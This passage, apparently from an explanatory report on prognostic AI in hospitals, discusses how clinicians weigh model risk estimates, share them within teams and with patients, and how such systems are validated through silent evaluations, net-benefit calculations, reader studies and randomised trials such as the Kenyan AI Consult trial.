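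A doctor who asks a language model for a prognosis should therefore not mention her own estimate, and should start a new conversation if she already has. A trained risk model is safer in this respect if it uses only test results and vital signs. If it also reads the notes, a colleague's entry such as "prognosis poor, family aware" can raise the risk estimate, and the doctor may then mistake that estimate for independent confirmation of her colleague's view.

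On a ward, judging first would mean hiding the score until the doctor has entered her own estimate. This would also keep doctors in practice at making their own estimates. It is practical before a planned conversation about goals of care, when a minute's delay does no harm, but it would be a bad idea for a sepsis alert or for a nurse deciding which of 30 patients to see first.

### Learning how reliable a system is

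In the trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, doctors still did worse with flawed advice after a 20-hour course in AI. Such general training may be less useful than a short briefing on what the particular system predicts, which patients it was tested on and where it does badly. But much of what people learn about an adviser's reliability comes from seeing how its advice turns out.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such feedback in four experiments. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that could change their minds. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong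 persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, so they could not tell from the conversations alone which was reliable.

People can learn to correct for a system's overconfidence when they get quick feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 lay people an AI's answers with its stated confidence and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. Participants with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. Learning was harder when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of the participants in that group failed to learn the pattern.

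Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a simple rule. After each trial, people adjust their trust in proportion to g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and v is the probability they had given to its being right. A similar rule for prognosis would compare death (1) or survival (0) with the predicted risk. If the predicted risk is 30%, each death raises the doctor's expectation of death by 0.7 units and each survival lowers it by 0.3. If that estimate is correct, the changes cancel out over 100 patients, with 30 deaths and 70 survivals. But each patient still shifts her expectation, and a dramatic case may shift it a lot.

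A doctor would need to see many patients to learn anything reliable about the system's accuracy from her own experience. Suppose it gives a 30% risk to patients on her ward whose true risk is 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need the outcomes of about 150 of them. At one such patient a week, that would take nearly three years, and the hospital may have replaced the model by then. Twenty doctors who pooled their patients could do it in about eight weeks, plus the 30-day wait for the last outcomes. It makes more sense for the hospital to collect the outcomes and report them to staff than to expect each doctor to learn this alone.

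If a warning leads staff to give treatment that saves patients, the warning can look wrong, even in pooled outcomes. Reports to staff should therefore show how the patients were treated as well as how many died. The hospital could also report separately on patients whose care didn't change after the estimate, but these patients may differ from the rest, for example because they had already declined intensive care.

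Doctors could get faster feedback from old cases. Using records from before the hospital installed the system, a doctor could estimate the risk for 50 patients, seeing the system's estimate and then the outcome after each one. The system's advice could not have influenced those outcomes, although the treating doctors' own prognoses could have. Fifty cases are too few to reveal a small error in calibration, but they could show her the kinds of patients for whom the system is badly wrong. She would need to recheck what she learned when treatment or the model changed.

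### What a prognosis display should contain

Clinicians interviewed about deterioration alerts in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* asked for the level of certainty, simple graphics with little text, colour coding and a defined purpose. One doctor trusted such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. Clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* wanted the software to warn them when not to trust a prediction, and wanted proof that the model was valid before using it. These are preferences, and the heat maps show that meeting a reasonable request may not improve decisions.

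The table gives a possible display for the 74-year-old man, with invented figures, and the evidence for each part.

| Element | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, period and risk | "Of 100 similar inpatients, about 30 die within 30 days" | Oncologists' estimates moved towards a survival time in months, but hardly changed with a relative rating |
| Range | "24% to 37%" | Clinicians ask for it; uncertainty displays have had mixed effects |
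| Missing or old data | "Lactate not yet back" | No direct test in the studies above |
| Main contributing facts | "Low oxygen, low albumin, spread of cancer" | Mixed results for explanations in diagnosis |
| Local record | "Of 400 patients here with similar scores, 116 died (29%)" | Qazi and colleagues tested general accuracy, but only together with traffic lights |
| Warning for unusual cases | "Few similar patients in the development data" | Case-by-case ratings helped in one diagnostic trial |
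| Purpose | "For care planning, not for decisions about intensive care" | Clinicians ask for it; effect on decisions not tested above |

The risk, the period it covers and any warning should be visible immediately, with the rest one click away, because a nurse with a full ward won't read seven lines for every patient. Warnings about missing data probably deserve priority even without a trial, since they are easy to produce and show the doctor exactly what to check. A green light to signal a reliable prediction is harder to justify, because it can encourage the doctor to stop checking and she has no way of knowing when it is wrong.

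A hospital could test these elements by randomly varying which version of the display its doctors see and checking which one improves their estimates most. It should remove any element that makes doctors more confident without making their revised estimates more accurate.

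## Sharing the prognosis within the team and with the patient

The ward nurse, the ward doctor and the palliative care team all receive the 74-year-old man's prognosis in some form. Their screens don't show whether the others have noticed it, or which of them should talk to him.

Sending a warning to more people can make a response less likely. Suppose a doctor follows up 60% of warnings when she knows that she is responsible for them. If three people receive each warning and all assume that someone else will deal with it, each might follow up only 20%. The chance that at least one of them responds is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, if they decide independently. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a hospital should name one person to act on each warning and tell the others who it is. Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence once they have all seen the score, because they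 may just be repeating it.

Staff also need to know whom to contact with questions. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a hospital nurse who gets an alert from a "virtual nurse" telling her to check on a patient at risk of falling. She never learns the sender's name or location, so she can't easily ask what prompted the alert or report an error. She is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story can't show how common this is.

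### Who knows what, and who speaks up

A transactive memory system is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. A doctor doesn't have to remember every patient's family circumstances if she knows that the nurse does. When a team uses a prognostic model, this shared knowledge has to include the model. Shaikh and Eppich argue that a team needs an accurate understanding of what information the AI has and when to trust its output. The man's team, for example, needs to know that the model has his albumin result but no information about whether he can get out of bed.

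Speaking up means volunteering a concern, an idea or information to someone who can act on it. Staff often stay silent because they doubt their knowledge or fear conflict. A worried nurse could point to a high prognostic score when she calls the doctor, but a low score may persuade her not to call.

*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) studied both in a simulation with 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss hospital. Working in teams of four, they diagnosed and treated a mannequin with a life-threatening condition such as septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and all participants had worked with it for at least six months. The ventilator supplied information about the patient but no prognosis.

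An observer classified 9,850 statements and actions from the recordings, and two senior doctors scored each team's care against a checklist. The researchers classed 22 teams as higher-performing and 23 as lower-performing, then looked at what came immediately after someone took information from the ventilator or from a colleague.

In the higher-performing teams, members offered new hypotheses and voiced doubts immediately after someone consulted the ventilator more often than expected by chance. Neither pattern was clear in the lower-performing teams. In both groups, members offered new hypotheses less often than expected after someone consulted a colleague. They also voiced doubts less often, though this pattern was less clear.

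The better teams differed from the others much more for doubts than for hypotheses. The study measured each pattern with a z-value, and a value above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. For doubts, the z-value was 5.09 in the better teams and 0.87 in the others. For hypotheses, the values were 3.01 and 1.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These are correlations, because the researchers didn't control which teams consulted the ventilator. Skilled teams may have had more attention to spare, both for reading the ventilator and for questioning the plan. A sudden fall in the patient's oxygen level could also make someone check the ventilator and then object to the treatment. The better teams didn't consult the ventilator significantly more often than the others, so the study gives no reason to think that consulting it more would improve care. The result for colleagues may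 be partly due to the fact that people usually answer when asked a question.

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt based on information from a machine than one based on information from a colleague. They also warn that staff who "hide behind the technology" may stop raising equally valid doubts of their own.

Later simulations have not settled the matter. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors chose drug and fluid doses for six simulated patients with sepsis, before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The doctors said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations and 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% of the unsafe ones if cases in which they asked for a senior opinion are included. Junior doctors asked for a senior opinion more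 often than senior doctors did (70% against 28%), so a junior doctor on a night shift needs to know whom to call about a doubtful recommendation.

In one of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded 5% of the time. Most of the doctors had rightly rejected the advice, so changing their minds would usually have meant moving them towards an unsafe dose. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that doctors ignore nurses. A fairer test would have the nurse object to bad advice that the doctor had accepted.

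*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4 chatbot with 12 specialists, each leading a team through a simulated diabetic emergency in a child. On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists rated its novelty at +1.4 but its efficiency at −1.2. They had to enter precise data and filter long answers at the busiest moments. The study had no comparison group and used a model that is now several generations old. A newer model's answers might need less filtering, but someone on the team would still have to read them, and the team leader is probably the worst person to do it.

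None of these studies tested a prognosis shared by a whole team. Even outside medicine, *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) finds that research has not yet shown how transactive memory works in practice when people collaborate with generative AI.

### AI advice in cancer team meetings

Many hospitals hold meetings at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a treatment plan for each cancer patient. Nikitaras and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Perez and colleagues that used a large language model in such meetings while the team deliberated. The model's input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations, replaced 3.4% and left the rest unchanged.

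These were treatment recommendations, not prognoses, and the percentages don't show whether the new plans were better. The teams may have changed some plans to correct an oversight and others because they gave the AI too much weight. Nikitaras and colleagues conclude that there isn't yet enough evidence to show that AI improves these teams' decisions or their patients' outcomes.

A team can also make its decision before it sees the advice. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a team discussed 17 patients as usual and then looked at recommendations from two language models. It improved its plan in one case, because the AI had flagged a follow-up examination that nobody had done yet. With so few patients, the true rate of such improvements could be from 0% to 29%. The choice between curative and palliative treatment depends heavily on prognosis. One model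 matched the team's choice in 16 of the 17 cases, and the other in only ten.

Most other studies measure only how often the AI and the team agree. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes one in Hyderabad, where an AI and a hospital team assessed 106 cases separately and their assessments showed moderate to high agreement. Such comparisons can't show what a team would do with the AI's advice, and the team isn't always right when the two differ.

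Agreement also depends on what the team tells the AI. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The AI agreed with the team in 66.7% of cases at first, and in 93.3% once the researchers told it whether surgeons might be able to remove the tumours. A surgeon who doesn't realise that the AI lacks this judgement may mistake its advice for a second opinion.

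This arrangement therefore requires someone to prepare a complete summary before the meeting, including how fit the patient is and what he wants, which a nurse may know better than the doctors. During the meeting, the doctors have to compare the AI's recommendation with their own in the few minutes they have for each patient. The chair could make objections easier by asking everyone for their view, starting with the most junior member, before showing the AI's recommendation.

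### Automatic calls to the rapid response team

A deteriorating patient can't wait for a team meeting. Nahass and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that sends warnings straight to the rapid response teams at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the hospitals use a modified Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. When the score passes 60, the software sends a message to the team's mobile devices, unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

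The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, 23.1% of those treated before the system was introduced died in hospital, compared with 18.6% of those treated afterwards. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care didn't increase significantly.

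The raw death rates correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death. Adjusting for differences in patients' risk reduced this to 18%, so part of the raw improvement probably came from a change in the mix of patients. Adjustment can't rule out that other changes in care over the same period contributed, so Pennic goes too far in writing that the study "proved" the system caused the fall.

The extra team visits probably don't explain the whole improvement either. An 18% fall in the odds would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Stays with an activation rose by 122 per 1,000. If those extra activations had produced the entire benefit, about one in four would have saved a life, which seems too many. The team may also have visited some patients sooner than it otherwise would have. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness,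 alerts in the record and the automatic messages.

Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the hospitals sent the alerts to the rapid response team, rather than to the bedside nurse or the attending doctor, to avoid delays and limit the administrative burden. The message gives the main reason for the alert. Sending alerts to the team makes it clear who should act, and nurses no longer have to persuade anyone that a patient needs help. But they may not know why the team has come, and they still have to tell it what the record leaves out. The attending doctor has to find out what the team changed.

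A hospital that adopts such a system should make clear that nurses can still call the team about a patient with a low score. The rules also depend on accurate records. If the 74-year-old man has chosen comfort care but nobody has recorded it, the software may send a team to give him treatment he has refused.

Other hospitals make the nurse and doctor respond together. A workflow handout from Stanford describes an alert, sent to both, that a patient has a 1 in 5 chance of needing intensive care or the rapid response team in the next 6 to 18 hours. They then hold a short discussion, called a huddle. The nurse records who took part and what they decided to do, and the doctors record the likely reason for the deterioration. If the patient stays at high risk, the alert repeats every 24 hours. This process takes more of their time than an automatic call, but it gives the nurse a set time to disagree.

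Success also means something different under the two arrangements. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, which studied a joint workflow for nurses and doctors, counted rapid response calls as part of the deterioration the workflow was meant to prevent. In New Jersey, a rise in these calls was part of the plan. Comparing the number of calls therefore can't show which arrangement works better.

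A different warning system has stronger evidence, from a randomised trial of about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch. The model analysed nurses' documentation as they entered it. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses tend to check on patients more often when they are worried about them, so a model like this may pass on their concern even when they haven't voiced it. But the trial tested the whole system, so it can't show whether this is why fewer patients died.

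### A trial with kidney transplant patients

A prognosis can also prompt a conversation with the patient. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports on PRIMA-AI, a trial at the Charité hospital in Berlin that tested whether giving doctors a prediction led to more of these conversations. The trial studied 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. If the transplant (the graft) fails, a patient has to choose between dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. Early planning may avoid an emergency start to dialysis.

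The researchers randomly assigned 40 patients to usual care and 36 to usual care plus a model that estimated the risk of losing the graft within a year. From the third month, the doctors of these 36 patients could see the estimate and the main factors behind it in the electronic record and were free to show it to the patient. Over 12 months, 39% of the patients in the AI group and 40% of the others reported talking with their transplant doctor about treatment options after graft loss. Distress, shared decision-making and the relationship between patient and doctor also did not differ significantly between the groups.

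The model performed well, with an AUC of 0.92 among the trial's patients, although only ten of them lost their grafts. But only one doctor reported using it at every visit, and the rest reported using it at 0% to 30% of visits. Doctors said that it had no immediate consequence for treatment, that they lacked time, and that it sat in a separate tab and gave no alerts. The cancer trials, by contrast, sent doctors lists and reminders, though the patients and settings were very different.

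The trial also had little chance of detecting a modest effect. Osmanodja and colleagues had planned for 122 patients and expected only 10% to 15% of the usual-care group to have a conversation, far below the actual 40%. The results are compatible with the AI cutting the odds of a conversation by two thirds or more than doubling them. Because the doctors seldom used the estimates, the similar levels of distress can't show that telling a patient the estimate is harmless.

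In the questionnaires patients completed at the start, 48% wanted to make the final decision about treatment for kidney failure themselves, 44% wanted to share it with their doctor and 8% wanted the doctor to make it. None wanted to leave everything to the doctor. On average, the doctor had slightly more control over decisions than patients preferred. But a patient who wants to choose between treatments may not want to hear the probability that their graft will fail.

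### Whether to tell the patient the number

A patient who doesn't know his prognosis may agree to treatment he would otherwise refuse, or put off plans until he is too ill to make them. In PRIMA-AI, four of the ten patients who lost their grafts needed emergency dialysis in hospital. But Osmanodja and colleagues note that doctors may consider it psychologically harmful to raise dialysis too early with a stable patient. Some patients also don't want to know their prognosis.

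Before she says anything about the risk, the doctor can tell the 74-year-old man that she has information about how the next few weeks could go, and ask how much of it he wants to hear. He may want the figure, a general description or nothing at all, or he may prefer her to talk to his daughter. If he declines, she can still ask what matters most to him and what he would want if he got worse. He may change his mind, so she should ask again if he faces a decision that depends on the prognosis, such as whether to go to intensive care.

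If he wants the number, she has to avoid making it sound more precise than it is. "Your risk is 30.4%" sounds like a measurement of him personally. She could instead describe what happens to 100 people with records like his, and add that another reasonable method might have given 20% or 40%. Words alone can mislead too, because one patient may take "high risk" to mean 30% and another 90%.

She also has to decide whether to tell him both her own estimate of 15% and the system's 30%. Reporting only the system's figure would hide her own judgement, while reporting only hers would withhold information he might want. She could tell him the estimates range from about 15% to 30% and explain why hers is lower. If both figures lead to the same decision, he may not need the detail.

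The doctor has good reasons to tell the patient that software produced the estimate, and in some places the law may require it. He can then ask what information the software used and correct anything wrong or missing. Not telling him could also damage his trust if he finds out later. But mentioning AI may lead him to give the figure too much weight or to dismiss it. The doctor can reduce both risks by explaining that the software compares his record with those of past patients, and by saying whether she agrees with the result.

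In a survey on medical AI, Bracic and colleagues found that respondents were more trusting when the AI performed better and when a clinician was present. They were also more trusting when told that the data were representative and when there was a system of governance. These findings suggest that doctors should stay involved and be able to explain how well the system works for patients like theirs. They don't establish whether a seriously ill patient would trust his doctor less after learning that she had used AI to estimate his chance of dying.

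The patient should also hear the prognosis from the right person. In the composite story by Wells and Park, an older man throws a shoe at a screen showing an "AI nurse". The software couldn't understand his accent, and he wanted to talk to a human about his follow-up care. The 74-year-old man could learn that he is on a list of people who may be dying when a palliative care nurse introduces herself before his ward doctor has spoken to him. He might also come across the 30% in his online record.

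To prevent this, the team could agree that the ward doctor will speak to him first. She would note in his chart what she told him, how much he wants to know and whom else she may tell, so that the nurse on the next shift doesn't give him a number he has asked not to hear.

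## How a system should be validated before and during use

A hospital may hear that a prognostic system predicts well, that its alerts are worth acting on, that it improves clinicians' judgement or that it improves patients' outcomes. Each claim needs a different kind of study. At City of Hope, for example, the model predicted deaths better than the oncologists did, but Zachariah and colleagues hid its predictions from the oncologists. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the model would have improved the oncologists' predictions or their patients' care.

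| Claim | Study that tests it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts well here | External validation, then silent evaluation | Whether staff would use it |
| Its alerts are worth acting on | Net benefit, calculated from the silent evaluation | Whether the action helps patients |
| Staff can use it safely | Early live evaluation | Whether care improves |
| Clinicians judge better with it | Reader study | What they would do on a busy ward |
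| Patients do better | Impact trial, preferably randomised | Which part of the programme helped, and whether the next version will too |

The cheaper studies should come first, because they can reveal faults before any patient is at risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a similar six-stage sequence, from building a model on old records to monitoring it after launch.

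### Silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, the system makes predictions for current patients, but the staff treating them can't see its output. External validation often uses old records that are already complete when they are analysed. A silent evaluation uses only the data available at the moment of prediction, so a late lactate result or a blood pressure that a nurse hasn't entered yet will be missing. It shows how many alerts the system would send, whether they would come early enough to help, and how well its predicted risks match local outcomes.

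*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that nearly failed at this stage. It used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images set aside from the original records, but only 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 kidneys scanned in the clinic between August and December 2020. The model flagged every one of them.

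Most of the problem was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new ones to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. After retraining, the model had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92 on another 711 kidneys, though it still flagged nearly half of those that didn't need surgery. A test on more archived JPEGs would have missed the fault, and a live launch would have exposed families to false warnings.

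A silent evaluation needs enough patients with the outcome. If 5% of patients die, a hospital has to follow 2,000 patients to observe 100 deaths. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. If only ten of the patients who died had kidney failure and the system flagged eight of them, the interval for that group would run from 44% to 97%, and the hospital would know very little about how well the system works for these patients.

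It also helps to track results over time, because a single figure for a whole period can conceal a recent decline. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital stored a model's hidden predictions for 1,052 admissions and checked them month by month for six months.

Many silent evaluations could be more thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 of them and found that most reported the AUC and similar measures. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found at the time, and the trials included relatively little on how staff would work with the system. The review also found no formal guidelines for such studies. One of its researchers, Melissa McCradden, wants silent evaluation to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to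 Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Even a thorough silent evaluation can't show how staff would respond to the alerts. It also raises an ethical problem, because a researcher might see a 90% risk for a patient nobody else is worried about. Before the evaluation starts, the hospital should decide whether anyone will look at individual scores and, if so, when that person must warn the ward.

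### When an alert is worth acting on

Once a hospital knows how many correct and false alerts to expect, it can calculate their net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. A doctor who would discuss goals of care at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary conversations for each necessary one. For her, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false alerts offset one correct alert.

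In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 died, and the system gave 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. At p = 10%, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095/9, or 0.029, which is equivalent to 29 correct alerts per 1,000 patients with no false ones. At p = 30%, which might suit a burdensome action such as an invasive procedure, each false alert counts for 3/7 of a correct one and the net benefit is about zero. The alert is therefore worth using to prompt a conversation but not an invasive procedure.

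The alert also has to do better than treating all patients alike. Acting for no one has a net benefit of zero.

| Risk at which one would act (p) | Follow the alert | Act for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.029 | −0.056 |
| 30% | −0.001 | −0.357 |

If an action is worthwhile even at a 1% risk, staff should do it for everyone and ignore the alert. In this example, the alert is useful when p, the lowest risk at which the action is worthwhile, is between about 1.2% (the risk among patients without an alert) and 29.6% (the share of alerts that are correct).

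The fairest comparison is with what clinicians already do. Suppose that, without the system, they identify 30 of the 50 patients who die and wrongly flag 60 others. At p = 10%, their net benefit is 0.023, so switching to the alert would add only 0.006, equivalent to six more correct alerts per 1,000 patients. A hospital might reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify the cost.

Net benefit depends on a judgement about p. Doctors and patients may disagree about that judgement, so analysts usually calculate net benefit for a range of p values. The formula also rests on the assumption that acting helps the patients who would otherwise have the outcome. An alert that prompts conversations can therefore have a high calculated net benefit even if the conversations do not help patients.

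### Early live evaluation

The next step is to show the output to a few staff and study what they do. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, these studies should examine whether the system is easy to use, when clinicians override it, whether they show automation bias, and whether it disrupts other work. A hospital might learn that the palliative care list arrives after the morning meeting, or that nurses can't tell whether anyone has acted on a flag.

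This is also a good time to change the design. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* studied an early version of AI Consult, a language-model tool in a network of Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. Clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four kinds of feedback. A later version checked their notes automatically, so they no longer had to remember to ask for feedback.

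Early studies can also reveal errors that an average would hide. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined such a tool in African primary care. In 8.0% of consultations, a risk in the clinician's original notes was completely absent from the revised notes. Clinicians adopted the tool's harmful and beneficial suggestions at different rates, so counting the good and bad suggestions would not have shown the tool's effect on care.

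Studies at this stage are usually too small to show that patients benefit or to detect rare harms. The first users may also be unusually enthusiastic, and they know they are being watched.

### A reader study with 12 surgeons

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same recorded cases with and without a system. In 2026, Chen, Tong and Deng reported one of the few such studies to test a prognostic tool. Twelve cancer surgeons assessed 166 past patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. They judged each case with and without the tool, five weeks apart, which made it harder to remember their first answers. According to the registry record, Veeva's *A multi reader multi case controlled clinical trial*, the tool was built for patients who have the bowel and liver tumours removed in one operation. The surgeons estimated the risks of recurrence and death over one, three and five years.

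With the tool, the surgeons' average AUC for predicting death within three years rose by 0.091, meaning they ranked about nine more pairs of patients correctly in every 100. They also took about half a minute less per case and felt more confident. Junior and mid-level surgeons gained the most.

This design lets each surgeon serve as their own comparison, and because the outcomes are already known, the researchers could study three-year mortality in about six months. But the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.001 to 0.181, so the true improvement could be negligible or very large. The study's 3,984 assessments came from only 12 surgeons. If surgeons differ widely in how much the tool helps them, the researchers would need more surgeons, because adding cases wouldn't narrow the interval much.

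Chen and colleagues provide evidence that a prognostic tool can improve surgeons' estimates, but a higher AUC doesn't show that the surgeons' percentages were better calibrated or that they could tell when the tool was wrong. It also doesn't show that the surgeons added anything to the tool, which would require comparing their assisted estimates with the tool's own. Because the patients had already been treated, the study can't show whether using the tool leads to better operations or longer lives.

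### The Kenyan trial

AI Consult has gone through more of these stages than most systems, although it advises on diagnosis and treatment, not prognosis. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, first evaluated it in live care at Penda's clinics. Across about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*).

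*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. The tool used GPT-4o to check what the officer entered in the record, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

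Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

The notes may have improved more than the care did, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The researchers found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics or unnecessary malaria drugs.

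The raw failure rates are also misleading because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another had 90 with and 585 without. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients had officers with the tool, the tool would look worse than it was. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

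The trial by Agweyu and colleagues makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. With the same degree of clustering, reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. For rarer events such as death or hospital admission, the number could exceed 100,000. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre (2026) that many conditions in primary care resolve on their own, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

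Patients probably missed some of the potential benefit because the officers often did not follow the advice fully. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered their response to the advice justified in only 28.4%.

Benefits are easier to detect where bad outcomes are common. Lin and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials of AI in cardiology and found that decision support reduced deaths by 16%, preventing one death for every 32 patients. These figures imply that about one in five patients died without decision support. If the same relative reduction applied to an outcome that affects 2% of patients, it would prevent only one case for about every 310 patients. The pooled trials rarely blinded staff or patients,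 and few compared the AI with a sham version, so the reduction may be somewhat overstated.

Published trials may also give too favourable a picture of medical AI as a whole. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024) that 70 of 86 trials had positive results, but these mostly concerned diagnostic yield or performance. Maru and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 80% of completed AI studies had not reported results within three years. If disappointing studies are more likely to go unpublished, the figure of 70 out of 86 overstates how often AI helps.

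### Whom to randomise

Randomising individual patients gives the most information for a given sample size, but it works only if a clinician can treat one patient with the system and the next as though it didn't exist. In the Penn trial of reminders, conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, so clinicians' habits can carry over. If that happens, both groups receive some of the benefit and the system looks less useful than it is.

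Randomising clinicians or wards reduces this problem but requires more patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor or ward and ρ is how strongly their outcomes resemble each other. The Kenyan researchers planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Their 9,000 patients therefore provided as much information as 6,000 randomised individually. If the 9,000 had come from 20 wards of 450 with the same ρ, the design effect would have been 3.5, and they would have provided only as much information as about 2,600 randomised individually.

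What to randomise depends on who acts on the advice. Randomising clinicians made sense in Kenya, where each officer worked alone in a consulting room. Even there, colleagues could share what they had learned, and a software error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool. The 74-year-old man's prognosis goes to a nurse, a doctor and a palliative care team, so a trial of that system should randomise wards. If the palliative care team serves every ward, the trial may have to randomise whole hospitals.

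### Which outcomes to choose

The main outcome should matter to patients, and the system should be able to influence it. For a sepsis alert, death within 30 days is suitable, along with a count of patients who received antibiotics they didn't need. For the man's palliative care list, the trial could measure his symptoms and whether his treatment matched what he said he wanted, because the team aims to relieve symptoms and plan care. Survival would be a poor main outcome there, but the trial should still count deaths, because a rise among flagged patients could mean that staff had given up on them too early.

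An outcome that is part of the programme is a poor measure of its success. If the software calls the rapid response team, an increase in calls shows only that the software is making them. Staff who know which group a patient is in may also record outcomes differently. In Kenya, the researchers who telephoned all patients on days 3 and 14 didn't know which patients' officers had the tool.

Combining several outcomes gives a trial more events to count, but the total can be hard to interpret. The Kenyan definition of treatment failure counted a second visit for a persistent cough the same as a death, so a system could reduce the total while making the most serious outcomes more common. A trial should also report each outcome separately, even if the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

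### When a model changes faster than a trial

The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that period, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Findings about how officers respond to alerts should last longer than findings about the quality of the advice, because even if a new model gives better advice, it won't necessarily make officers more willing to follow a red alert.

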